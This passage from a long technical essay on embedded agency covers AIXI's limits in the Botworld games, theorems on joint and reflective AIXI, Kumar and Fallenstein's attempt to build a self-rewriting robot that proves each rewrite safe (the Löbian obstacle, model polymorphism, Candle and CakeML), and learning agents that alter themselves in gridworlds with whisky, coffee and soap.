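Computation produces heat, and a cautious Omega defects if it notices Rob warming up. If Omega notices with probability *d*, a robot that does the computation and exploits earns 3 − 2*d* on average, while one that skips the computation and cooperates earns 2. Skipping the computation is better when *d* is above one half. AIXItl can't skip it, because it runs through an enormous number of programs before every action, even when it ends up cooperating, so it earns 1 if Omega always notices the heat.

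Botworld has no heat, and the public account of a step doesn't include how many ticks a robot used, so a designer would need to add a rule to build this game. The example still makes the problem more general, because it shows that an agent's program can affect the world through side effects that nobody chose as outputs, and readable code is only an extreme case.

One reader objected that people can't stop their brains from emitting heat or reprogram themselves by willpower, so AIXI is no worse off than people here. Another pointed out that people can use external means that others can verify, such as sitting in ice water or taking a sedative. Soares replied that an ideal agent should be able to win even if people can't. That standard is reasonable for an ideal agent, but it weakens the claim that AIXI lacks an ability people have.

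### Is the Precommitment game rigged?

For any agent, someone can design a world that punishes it. Soares accepted this but argued that Omega doesn't single out AIXItl, because Omega trades with any robot that arranges the registers correctly. He thought a self-modifying agent should recognise what Omega requires after enough rounds, especially if it can read Omega's program. By the standard suggested earlier, the game is a fair test of a robot that can learn Omega's condition and has time to meet it.

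The comparison with the winning program is less fair. One reader pointed out that this program succeeds because its programmer already knew the rules. An agent that could rewrite itself but didn't know the rules would almost certainly replace itself with something useless. It could win only if rewriting were so difficult that it learned enough about the world before ruining itself by accident.

Botworld's rules strengthen this objection. The program needed in register 6 is a tree with 37 nodes, and there are about 4.6 × 10^19 trees of that size, so trial and error would almost never find it. If Rob put a wrong tree in register 0, the machine would probably fail to decode it and erase every register, including those that held the learner. The registers would then stay erased in all later rounds.

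Long training wouldn't guarantee success even without this danger. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI explores too little and can retain the bias of its initial weights indefinitely. The paper mentions remedies such as adding an exploration component or a preference for gaining knowledge, but more exploration also gives an agent that can overwrite itself more chances to erase itself.

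Soares admitted that he didn't know how to train such an agent, or whether anyone could. The game therefore shows that some program earns $100 where AIXItl earns $1, but not that any general learner can earn the $100. Nobody in the discussion gave an example of a general learner that had.

### Could AIXI learn that it has a body?

Some readers thought that AIXI would discover its situation on its own. Its predictor considers every computable hypothesis, including programs that simulate a robot with a camera, motors and a computer inside. As simpler hypotheses fail, it should give more weight to those that describe the robot correctly. If a person can learn from evidence that she has a brain, it would be strange if a learner this general couldn't learn the equivalent about itself.

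This is partly right, because AIXI could learn a great deal about its robot body, for example that its actions affect the world through a particular motor and will stop having any effect if that motor breaks. One reader added that some hypotheses describe a world that is affected by AIXI's output until a certain moment and by a successor's output after that, which is a fair description of being rewritten.

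However, AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the programs it uses as hypotheses can contain an exact copy of it. The hypothesis about a successor would also need a high weight before the first rewrite in order to guide it. One reader doubted that it could gain that much weight without evidence from a rewrite, and a mistaken rewrite may leave no agent to learn from the result.

The planning half of the formula creates another problem. It takes the maximum over future actions, so AIXI plans as if the same maximisation will choose every later action. The reader who had argued hardest for AIXI eventually concluded that the Cartesian boundary lies here. No matter how faithfully a hypothesis simulates the robot, AIXI supplies the next action from outside the simulation, so the simulated robot's thoughts never determine what it does.

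This dispute doesn't affect the score in the Precommitment game. Even if AIXItl understood Omega perfectly, and so knew which registers to change, it would have no command for changing them.

### Letting AIXItl write the registers

Letting AIXItl's output control all of Rob's registers is an obvious repair, but Soares replied that the result is no longer AIXItl. After the first rewrite, the formula no longer determines what the robot does, and the theorems about AIXItl stop applying.

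A reader then proposed a design that keeps AIXItl in charge. Each cycle has four parts:

1. Give AIXItl the current state of the machine as its observation.
2. Take AIXItl's action to be a new program for the robot.
3. Save a backup of the machine.
4. Run the new program, which must end by restoring the backup.

The new program has no access to the backup, and the reader suggested writing this program in a language in which every program finishes. AIXItl models an action as configuring a robot and letting it run. That model doesn't include the fact that the robot also contains AIXItl.

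This design can pass Omega's check, because Omega looks only at registers 0 to 7 and the backup can be in a higher one. Suppose register 8 contains a program that restores the backup. After Rob moves right in step 1, AIXItl chooses the arrangement Omega requires, with 8 in place of X, and passes the check in step 2. Rob then drops its cargo in step 3, and when the loop in register 7 ends, the machine runs the program in register 8, which restores AIXItl. AIXItl sees $100 worth of cargo on the ground, lifts it in step 4 and goes home in step 5. The design needs a processor fast enough for AIXItl to choose each action within a step, but Soares had already allowed Rob a very large machine.

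Some details of the proposal have to change before it works in Botworld. The wait loops end only because the rules empty register 2, so a language in which every program finishes would exclude them, and the designer has to make an exception. The instruction to restore the backup has to go where register 7 passes on control, because the first jump would overwrite it if it were at the end of the running program.

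Even if the new program can't touch the backup, it can still erase it by causing an error, because any error clears every register. The designer must therefore reject programs that could take `Nil` apart, overfill a register or crash in some other way. This would probably rule out many useful programs along with the dangerous ones.

With these changes, the robot can win and is still AIXItl in a clear sense, because the same formula chooses every configuration as long as the backup survives. Soares's reply concerned an agent that rewrites itself permanently, so it doesn't refute this design. But nothing in the formula protects the backup, so the designer has to, and the world can always contain an Omega that objects to the backup itself. The reader acknowledged this and suggested letting AIXItl choose where to store the backup. That would help against an Omega that wanted a particular register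 empty, but not in the do-nothing game, where a robot passes only if its program can never restart.

| What AIXItl's output controls | Precommitment | Do-nothing game | HeatingUp | Does AIXItl stay in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register 2 only | Cannot win | Cannot win | Always heats up | Yes |
| All registers, without a backup | Can win, but one bad rewrite may be final | Can win once | Can stay cool, but may never restart | Only until the first rewrite |
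| All registers, with an enforced restore | Can win | Cannot win | Can stay cool if it switches itself off before Omega measures | Yes, while the backup survives |

"Can win" here means that a winning action exists, not that AIXItl would find it. Its chance of finding the right trees at random is as small as before, but a reliable backup would let it survive its failures.

### What the game tests

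Another reader blamed what he called the router, the part of the robot that turns AIXItl's output into commands. If Rob's router couldn't produce "move right", even the most intelligent agent would never reach Omega, and its reasoning wouldn't be at fault. The reader thought the Precommitment game was such a case, and that a convincing argument against AIXItl should depend on what it would choose to do.

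He seems right about the score. With AIXItl's output connected only to register 2, a chooser that knew everything about Botworld would also get $1. A designer could store Omega's arrangement in Rob's memory in advance and have it take over for steps 2 and 3 of each round. AIXItl would then collect the $100 as soon as it learned to move right, lift the cargo and go home, without knowing anything about registers. The formula would be the same in both cases, so the difference in score comes from the wiring.

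This criticism does not refute Soares's narrower claim that building an intelligent machine takes more than approximating AIXI more closely. The builder also has to decide which parts of the machine the agent controls, how it returns after a rewrite and what it must never overwrite. AIXI's theory doesn't cover any of these decisions, because it assumes that the agent's program can't be modified. A bigger AIXItl with the original wiring would make no progress on them. Several of Soares's critics accepted this, and some said they had never believed otherwise.

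The games provide much less evidence that AIXI reasons badly about itself. To test that claim, one would need to use a wiring that lets the agent win, then analyze whether AIXItl's predictions would lead it to the right rewrite. Neither Soares nor his critics did that analysis.

### What Wyeth and Hutter proved

Researchers often claimed that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent, but Cole Wyeth couldn't find a solid formal proof. Wyeth and Hutter therefore studied joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions along with its observations and rewards. Their results concern prediction, not reading or rewriting a program.

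The two agents learn differently from the same history. Let hypothesis *i* have initial weight *w_i* and assign probabilities *ν_i*. At each time *t*, the agent has history *h_t*, takes action *a_t* and receives *e_t*, an observation and a reward. After some time, the hypothesis counts in proportion to

$$\text{AIXI: } w_i\prod_t \nu_i(e_t\mid h_t,a_t)\qquad\qquad \text{joint AIXI: } w_i\prod_t \nu_i(a_t\mid h_t)\,\nu_i(e_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

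Joint AIXI therefore treats its own action as evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight and predict the same observations, but the first gave the agent's latest action a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.1. AIXI still weights them equally, but joint AIXI favours the first by nine to one. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a form of evidential decision theory.

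Their first theorem adapts an earlier result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about bit sequences in which every second bit copies the one before it. An adversary can choose the other bits so that the probability joint AIXI's universal predictor assigns to the correct copy keeps falling below some fixed level under 1. No computer program can generate such a sequence.

Their next theorem applies this to the copying environment, where the reward is whatever bit the agent outputs. For some actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole series of true rewards shrinks to zero. For example, if it gives the true reward a probability of 0.9 in each of fifty cycles, the probability of the series falls to about 0.5 per cent.

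Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses. If that hypothesis has an initial weight of 1/1,000, AIXI never gives the true series a probability below 1/1,000. Joint AIXI's predictor therefore does not dominate AIXI's, which is the third theorem. One predictor dominates another if the probability it assigns is always at least some fixed fraction of the other's, and many guarantees about learning depend on this property. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's predictor doesn't dominate joint AIXI's either.

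The positive results depend on rescaling the universal predictor's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to one. Without this correction they add up to less, because some programs stop printing. If the predictor gives 0.6 to one bit and 0.1 to the other, dividing both by 0.7 makes them about 0.86 and 0.14. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that the corrected predictor eventually learns any bits that a program can compute from what came before, even if an adversary chooses the rest. A corrected joint AIXI therefore learns any deterministic environment that keeps responding. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is an open question, though Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does.

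Botworld is deterministic, so the positive theorem would apply to a corrected joint AIXI that chose Rob's commands from outside the grid in endless rounds of the Precommitment game. This agent would learn to predict Omega's refusals almost perfectly but would still earn at most $1 per round.

Wyeth and Hutter also mention a mixture that lets hypotheses predict actions but weights them only by how well they predict observations and rewards. This mixture dominates the predictors of both AIXI and joint AIXI, so it can't fail on the copying environment in the same way. The failure therefore depends on using the agent's actions as evidence about which hypothesis is true, not on including actions in the model.

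These theorems only partly establish the common belief that joint AIXI fails, because joint AIXI might never choose the adversary's actions. AIXI's hypotheses still don't include an exact copy of AIXI. Soares's claim about the Precommitment game also still holds for the wiring he chose, because it doesn't depend on what AIXI can predict.

### Agents that can predict themselves

Before these theorems, MIRI researchers had built a version of AIXI that can be one of its own hypotheses. Reflective AIXI, from 2015, considers programs that can query a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that query the same oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. The agent is then no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, and the true history can be among its hypotheses.

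Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. At least one reflective oracle is computable in the limit, meaning a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. Reflective AIXI therefore has an approximation algorithm that can be stopped at any time. A serious limitation is that reflective AIXI assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves its treatment of self-improvement unclear. It also has no reason to save computation, which is the whole point of HeatingUp.

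Self-AIXI, from 2023, is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment. It starts by treating the two as independent, so it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the environment. It plans only one step ahead.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines these ideas. Each of its agents' hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, its learning and everything around it. With reflective oracles, the true universe can be among the hypotheses even when it contains other agents of the same kind. The paper proves that if simpler universes have more weight, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other. This is because a universe with several similar agents has a shorter description than one with unrelated agents. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so two copies reasoning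 this way could both move in Botworld's Prisoner's Dilemma.

This removes the barrier in AIXI's predictions, but not the one in Rob's wiring. An agent with this kind of model could represent that Omega refuses it because of its program, but it would still get $1 if its only output went to register 2.

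## Building an agent that rewrites itself and checks the rewrite

A robot that can write to all of its registers can win the Precommitment game, but a bad rewrite may leave it unable to rewrite itself again. It would be safer if it first proved that the new program was no worse than the old one. Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist then at the University of Cambridge, and Benja Fallenstein, who had designed Botworld with Soares, set out to build such a robot. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, recommended a grant of $36,750 for the project. Kumar and Fallenstein wrote in their proposal that the known solutions to the logical problems were pen-and-paper proofs, which existing software for formal reasoning did not support well. They wanted to find out whether the details worked and how much labour an implementation would take.

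Kumar and Fallenstein's task was to build a Botworld robot that could turn itself into a provably safe robot of the same overall design. They left the meaning of "safe" open, so it could mean, for example, that a particular robot survives. A successor could also raise the standard, say from guaranteeing its player $5 to guaranteeing $8. The task is hard because the successor must be able to replace itself in the same way.

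### The suggester and the verifier

The robot's program has two parts. The suggester is large, clever and untrusted, while the verifier is small and simple enough for people to check. Together they choose a command as follows:

1. The robot receives an observation, and a simple fixed rule, the fallback policy, supplies a default command.
2. The suggester looks for a better command. It returns one along with a proof that this command is at least as good as the default.
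3. The verifier checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the robot issues the suggested command. Otherwise it issues the default.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, state exactly what the proof must establish. Let EU(*o*, *a*) be the expected utility of taking action *a* after observation *o*, and let π_fb be the fallback policy. The proof has to derive the inequality

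$$EU(o,a)\;\ge\;EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))$$

in some fixed formal theory *T*, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The robot never has to calculate EU. It only needs a definition of EU that a proof can refer to.

Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so the verifier can stay simple however complicated the suggester becomes. A bad suggester may miss opportunities, but it can't make the robot choose anything worse than the default, provided that *T* proves only true statements and the definition of EU describes the world correctly. In Botworld the designer would also have to limit the suggester's ticks, so that a long search doesn't make the robot lose its turn.

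Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing" as a default. Nobody can write a simple rule that solves the world's hardest problems, but doing nothing is unlikely to destroy the world. Doing nothing is less safe for a Botworld robot with an enemy in its square, so a designer might prefer moving away as the default.

An action in this model includes both what the robot does to its surroundings and the program it will have afterwards. Keeping the old program is therefore one more action. To install a new program, the suggester has to prove the same inequality it would have to prove for lifting an item.

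### Why the parent can't vouch for the child

Suppose a parent robot considers turning itself into a child with a better suggester, its own fallback policy and a verifier for the same theory *T*. The parent can't predict what the child will do in every situation. If it could, it would have little use for a better suggester. It can reason only about the child's general design, and Kumar and Fallenstein call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. The same difficulty arises when a robot has to rely on a more capable robot it didn't build.

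Fallenstein and Soares write the expected utility of installing the child as

$$EU(o,a)=P'(*)\,EU'_*+\sum_{o'}P'(o')\,EU'(o',\pi'(o'))$$

Here π′ is the child's policy, EU′ measures the results of the child's actions, and *P*′(*o*′) is the probability that the child next observes *o*′. The term with the asterisk covers the case where the Cartesian boundary breaks down before the child can act on an observation, for instance because another robot has destroyed the child. EU′_* is the expected utility in that case.

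The parent's argument then starts with the child's fallback policy. Suppose the child has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed, which is worth 0, and otherwise earns 0.4 by following its fallback policy. Installing a child that always used the fallback would be worth 0.36. If the parent's own default is worth 0.3, the child is a good choice as long as its actual commands are never worse than its fallback commands.

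By reading the child's program, the parent can establish that the child issues either its fallback command or a command for which its verifier has accepted a proof. In the first case there is nothing more to show. In the second, the parent knows that *T* proves the child's command to be at least as good as the fallback, and it still has to conclude that the command really is at least as good. If □_T φ stands for "*T* proves φ", the parent needs the principle

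$$T\vdash \Box_T\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$$

for every sentence φ that the child might rely on. The symbol ⊢ means that the theory on its left proves what is on its right.

People who trust *T* accept this step, and they rely on it when they decide to build the parent. But the parent has to carry it out inside *T*. When φ is the false sentence 0 = 1, proving the principle in *T* amounts to proving in *T* that *T* is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this strength that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, which also produced the spurious proof about the five-dollar bill, a theory with the principle would prove every φ it covers. It would therefore prove that every command is at least as good as the fallback in every situation, and the verifier would approve even an attack on the robot it was supposed to protect.

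ZFC doesn't contain the principle, and if ZFC is consistent, as mathematicians generally assume, this disaster does not occur. But without the principle, the parent can't finish its argument, so it refuses to install even an obviously harmless child. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, in 2013.

Fallenstein and Soares give a version of the problem that hardly mentions formal proof, which suggests that formal proof isn't to blame. An agent wants somebody to press a button, and it doesn't care when. It can press the button now or leave everything, including its own program, as it is. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will get pressed later. Either way the goal is met, so waiting is fine. The next self is in the same position and waits too, so nobody ever presses the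 button.

Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. It arises whenever an agent has enough trust in its successor's reasoning, and it also affects a system by Christiano and others that replaced proofs with probabilities to get around the Löbian obstacle. An agent using ZFC escapes the paradox because it cannot justify waiting, so it falls back on pressing the button. A repair for the obstacle therefore has to let agents trust harmless successors without letting them wait forever.

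Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an older design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful, runs into the obstacle in two ways. It can't prove that a successor with the same proof checker is trustworthy. It also can't prove that any particular rewrite would do strictly better than staying as it is. If it stays as it is, it keeps running a checker that it can't prove consistent. An inconsistent checker accepts anything, so it might by luck accept the best possible policy, which no rewrite could beat.

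### Descending trust

A theory can trust a weaker theory without contradiction. Fallenstein and Soares start with ZFC as *T*₀ and build each stronger theory by adding the axioms that say the previous one can be believed:

$$T_{n+1}\vdash \Box_{T_n}\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$$

A robot whose verifier uses *T*₇ can then install a child that uses *T*₆, by the argument given above. That child can install a grandchild that uses *T*₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the robot uses *T*₀ and can't rewrite itself again. Kumar and Fallenstein's example starts at *T*₁₀₀, which only delays this limit. Each child also reasons in a weaker theory than its parent, even though each rewrite is supposed to be an improvement.

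This is less of a handicap in a Botworld game because the number of steps is fixed. If a robot considers one rewrite per step, *T*₅ is enough for five steps. A robot that doesn't know how many steps it will run can't choose a theory this way.

Fallenstein had also found an infinite sequence of theories that lets an agent keep rewriting itself without ever having to stop. Each theory can prove that the next one's theorems are true, but only for theorems of the form "for every *l*, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. An example is "up to step *l*, the robot has not destroyed its neighbour". "Somebody will press the button eventually" does not have this form, because no finite wait can refute it. The sequence can still handle a sum of rewards over an endless future if the total is computable and later rewards count for less and less. Fallenstein and Soares considered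 this result more promising than a countdown.

### Model polymorphism

Kumar and Fallenstein chose another approach for their robot, called model polymorphism. It replaces the fixed level of the theory with a variable κ:

$$T_{\kappa+1}\vdash\forall n.\;\Box_{T_\kappa}\varphi(\bar n)\rightarrow\varphi(n)$$

Here *n* can be the code number of a candidate program, and *n̄* is the numeral that represents it inside the theory, so one theorem covers every candidate. A theory and the one it trusts are still one level apart, but the robot never commits to a number of levels.

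*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements this for higher-order logic, or HOL, a language for mathematics that can quantify over functions and sets as well as individual objects. Its example is an operating system that may replace itself with an update but must never overwrite a certain file. Programmers can avoid the problem by verifying the proof checker once and requiring every update to keep it, but the problem returns if an update may also change the part that decides on further updates.

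Let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that version *v*, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for *t* updates. Let LCA(*t*) be the assumption that there are *t* different strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach by combining smaller sets or collecting all their subsets. A set of such a size is large enough to contain a complete model of HOL. A theory that assumes one more of these cardinals can therefore show that whatever the weaker theory proves is true.

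The system installs version *v* only if somebody supplies a proof of

$$\forall t.\;LCA(t)\rightarrow Safe(t,v)$$

Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem says that if this sentence is provable, then

$$\forall t.\;LCA(t+1)\rightarrow Safe(t,v)$$

Trusting the proof therefore requires assuming one more cardinal, but installing *v* also uses up one update. Suppose the current version has to be safe for three updates and may assume three cardinals. Once it has installed *v*, two updates are left, and the proof about *v* assumed two cardinals for those. Trusting that proof brings the number to three, which the current version is allowed. The same holds for every *t*, so the current version satisfies the same condition that it imposes on *v*. Version *v* can repeat the argument about its own successor in the same theory, so the theory does not have to get weaker with each rewrite.

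To conclude that the first version is safe for any number of updates, people have to accept LCA(*t*) for every *t*. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this holds in a model built from a Mahlo cardinal, which is a much stronger assumption than a single inaccessible cardinal, though set theorists use it fairly often. Such large infinite sets are needed only for the robot's trust in its own proofs, not for its surroundings on the grid. The conclusion covers every finite number of updates but nothing beyond that, so it suits goals such as keeping a neighbour alive better than goals such as eventually pressing a button.

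### Botworld inside a theorem prover

A theorem prover is a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step. Kumar and Fallenstein defined Botworld's rules in the theorem prover HOL4, so that "this robot survives the next step" became a statement the prover could check. Their robots run programs written in CakeML instead of constrees. CakeML is a functional language whose compiler has been proved correct. Another tool translates HOL functions into CakeML and proves that each translated program computes the same results as the original function. In principle, one chain of proof can then connect the text of a robot's program to the state of the grid.

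To compare two commands, a robot needs some way to represent a world in which it issues the command that it will not in fact issue. The formal version uses a state with a hole, which is a Botworld state in which the robot's own choice is blank. Filling the hole with the suggested command gives one complete grid, and filling it with the default gives another. The rules of Botworld settle the future of both. Let *h* be the state with a hole, *h*[*c*] the same state with command *c* filled in, and *U* the utility of the future that follows. For a suggested command *a* and a default *d*, the inequality becomes

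$$U(h[a])\ge U(h[d])$$

A robot sees only its own square, so the proof would be a guarantee only if it covered every *h* that fits what the robot has observed.

This way of handling alternatives avoids the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that knows it won't take the ten can prove nonsense from "if I take the ten." With a hole, the comparison is between a grid containing a robot that has taken five dollars and a grid containing a robot that has taken ten. Each side is an ordinary calculation that doesn't depend on what the robot will do.

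If the hole removes only one robot's choice, it has a drawback in games with copies. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, the copy's program is part of *h* and produces the same command however the robot fills its own hole. Staying then looks better than moving, as it does under causal decision theory, so both robots stay. A designer could put the hole wherever the program occurs, but would then need a rule for recognising the program when somebody has written it differently.

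### What they finished

Kumar presented the results at a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. By then the parts stood as follows:

| Part | Purpose | State in January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| CakeML | Runs the robots' programs | Finished |
| Translator from HOL to CakeML | Turns definitions into programs that provably match them | Finished |
| Candle, a theorem prover written in CakeML | Gives the robot a trustworthy proof checker | In progress |
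| Botworld's rules in HOL | Determine what each command leads to | Written |
| Model polymorphism library | Lets the robot rely on its successor's proofs | In progress |
| Suggester-verifier | Chooses the robot's commands | Designed |
| Correctness proof for the suggester-verifier | Shows that the robot never does worse than its default | Partly done |

No robot had replaced itself. Kumar thought such a robot was possible but would take more effort than he and Fallenstein had expected. He estimated 4 person-years, on top of more than 25 that had already gone into the prerequisites. The grant could have paid for only a small part of that.

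One difficulty he named was running code that the suggester supplies. In theory, the suggester-verifier calls the suggester and waits for its answer. CakeML at that time had no verified way to take a program as data and execute it, so Kumar and Fallenstein inserted the suggester's text into the robot's program. Changing the suggester would then require a whole new program. The old constree machine could execute any tree it was given, but nothing would have protected the verifier from a hostile one.

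The other difficulty was the number of definitions. The robot states its proofs in the logic of its own checker, which initially contains nothing about Botworld. The suggester's proof must therefore include an internal copy of Botworld, the utility function and the machinery for model polymorphism. Fallenstein and Kumar's software from 2015 connects the inner copy of HOL with the outer one by showing, one definition at a time, that each has the same meaning in both. The software took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script. Doubling the number of definitions more than doubles its running time, so it was poorly suited to Botworld's long list of rules. Kumar and Fallenstein began a replacement that treats as many definitions as possible as axioms, along with tools for moving statements between the levels.

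### What has changed since

Candle is now complete. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, Candle's developers, including Kumar, have proved that every theorem it exports is valid in higher-order logic (HOL), and the proof extends down to the machine code that the processor executes. A robot could therefore use a proof checker that has itself been proved correct, at least for the ordinary axioms of HOL.

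CakeML programs can now also compile and run code that did not exist when they started, using an instruction called Eval that Sewell, Myreen and colleagues (2023) added in *Cakes That Bake Cakes*. Proving the compiler correct was harder than compiling at run time, because the compiler makes more than 30 passes over a program and the proof had to define what a new block of machine code means at each one. They solved this with a list, which exists only in the proof, of all the programs that Eval will ever receive. At each stage the proof looks up the next program on the list and checks that the machine code is its compiled form.

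Eval suits a suggester well because new code can call the existing program and exchange values with it but cannot forge a theorem. Candle follows an old design in which only a small kernel can create objects of type "theorem", and the language enforces this whatever the new code does. However, Eval works only on Linux machines with one family of processors, and the program never frees the memory that new code occupies, which could matter to a robot that tries a new suggester at every step.

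Neither advance was made for Botworld, and neither speeds up the copying of definitions into the inner logic. The slowness of that copying may still be a serious problem. *svenvs*, an unreviewed personal project by emberian from 2026, uses Candle to check a system's changes to itself. emberian left the Löb step as an unproved assumption, citing the processor time and memory that Fallenstein and Kumar's library would need.

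Nobody appears to have resumed work on the Botworld robot. Kumar, by then a safety researcher at DeepMind, said in an interview for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection was a massive undertaking. He said the team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and learned what a prototype would take. He also mentioned MIRI's logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time, as a possible alternative. The 2017 presentation had already proposed extending the suggester-verifier to this kind of reasoning, because a robot that accepts only proofs must reject every rewrite that is very likely to be good but not proven to be.

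The general idea still has supporters. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in verification and language models makes it worth requiring proofs for a system's changes to itself, so that we can prove properties of the system even as it changes.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, avoid the Löbian obstacle by keeping the checker out of the agent's reach. Their agents use a language model to write proofs for Lean, another theorem prover, and can rewrite their own prompts, tools and working methods. A fixed program outside the agent rechecks each finished proof, runs the agent's code in separate processes, and undoes or rejects any change to the checker's files. Over 15 generations, the best agent's success rate on 244 problems reserved for testing rose from 12.7 to 45.1 per cent,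 though not steadily. The system tests each rewrite on practice problems and records the results instead of requiring a proof that the rewrite is an improvement, so no agent has to establish that its successor's reasoning is sound. This depends on a Cartesian boundary around the checker. Botworld's rules provide no such boundary, because a robot's verifier sits in registers that the robot can overwrite and other robots can take apart.

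## Putting a learning agent into the world

Nobody has finished a Botworld robot that can rewrite itself, partly because every piece of it has to be inside the world. It is easier to take an ordinary learning program, keep most of it outside the world, and let the environment affect one part of it. Researchers can run such an agent thousands of times and count its failures.

The programs in question use reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. A common method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. After receiving reward *r* and arriving in state *s*′, the agent moves the estimate a little towards

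$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With a small probability, called its exploration rate, it acts at random instead, so that it also learns about other actions. In the standard theory, nothing in the environment can change the table, the exploration rate, the list of actions or the reward signal.

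### Whisky, coffee and soap

Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, a master's thesis, drops most of these protections at once. An agent in this model has a brain (a learning algorithm with its memory), a set of actions and a set of sensors. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the rule for the next state depends on the current state and the agent's action. In Miles's version, the rule also covers the agents:

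$$T:(\text{state},\ \text{agents},\ \text{actions})\rightarrow(\text{next state},\ \text{next agents})$$

At each timestep, each brain receives readings from its sensors, chooses an action and updates itself. *T* then changes the world and the agents together, so the environment can alter an agent's brain, give the agent a new sensor or delete the agent.

The first test world is a 10-by-10 grid with a goal, a few walls and one cell of whisky. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and sends the agent back to its starting cell. Entering the whisky cell permanently sets the exploration rate to 0.9, so nine moves in ten are random. Miles ran the agents for 20,000 timesteps and published curves of their total reward. Q-learning did badly because it has to explore, and exploring eventually takes it into the whisky. By the time it has evidence of the whisky's effect, it can no longer act on that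 evidence.

Miles then added a cell of coffee that sets the exploration rate back to 0.05. Q-learning learned to drink the coffee and stay away from the whisky, because its table was still intact. It failed again with a cell of soap that clears the table, because the agent lost its evidence against the soap along with everything else it had learned.

Miles's own algorithm, just-copy-it, tries out each modification on a copy:

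1. Use Q-learning on the actions that don't modify the agent.
2. When a sensor reports an untested modification nearby, create a copy that takes it.
3. Wait 1,000 timesteps and record the copy's reward.
4. Delete the copy, and take the modification only if the copy's average reward was higher than the agent's own.

This agent learned to avoid both the whisky and the soap, though in one run it drank the whisky because the copy had been lucky. It also consistently refused a useful camera that would have let it see further. The camera looked harmful because the wider view made the copy's table too large to fill in during the test.

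The second world is a file system in which the agent earns reward by sorting files. It also contains three programs that change the agent that runs them. One adds a more efficient sorting method, one removes every sorting action, and one clears the agent's table. A Q-learner that could run programs lost its sorting actions and earned no further reward. A Q-learner that couldn't run them did reasonably well, and just-copy-it gained the better sorting method and avoided the other two programs.

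The suggester-verifier needs a proof before it accepts a rewrite, whereas just-copy-it needs only a trial and so avoids the Löbian obstacle. But the trial depends on very favorable conditions, in which sensors warn the agent of every modification, copying carries no penalty, and any harm stays with the copy. Miles admits that the algorithm would be defeated by soap that cleared every agent's memory or by a bomb that went off after a million timesteps.

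Miles's sensors are also much stronger than inspection in Botworld, because a sensor can be any function of the state and the agents. In his version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver has a sensor that reports with 98 per cent accuracy whether the hitchhiker will pay. Botworld's driver needs hundreds of thousands of ticks to find this out. Unlimited sensors also permit contradictions. If each of two sensors returns the other's output, neither has a definite value. Botworld prevents this by copying inspected memories before any machine runs, and Miles suggests limiting the resources of brains and sensors.

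### Whisky that wears off

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced the whisky in a milder form, where the agent starts every episode sober. Reaching a gold coin gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode, drinking the whisky on the way gives 5, and each timestep gives −1. Drinking raises the exploration rate to 0.9, and the agent can observe whether it has drunk.

Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a version of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, for a million timesteps. They used 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Rainbow learned to drink the whisky. When they replaced its learning rule with one called SARSA, it learned to walk around. SARSA moves its estimate towards

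$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next, random or not.

Suppose the gold is five steps away through the whisky and seven steps away around it, and a drunk agent needs 40 steps on average. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning's estimate is 5 + 50 − 5 = 50 for the path through the whisky and 50 − 7 = 43 for the detour, so the agent drinks. These estimates assume that the agent will take the best action at every later step, which a drunk agent usually doesn't. The true average return for drinking is 55 − 40 = 15. SARSA's estimate includes the drunk agent's extra steps, so it is near 15 and the agent takes the detour.

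The failure is quite specific to one learning rule. Leike and colleagues note that Rainbow soon avoids the whisky if it learns from three consecutive rewards at a time, and they set this number to one to keep the contrast clear. SARSA's success depends on the agent sobering up between episodes. In Miles's version, where the whisky's effect is permanent, SARSA would learn to avoid it too late.

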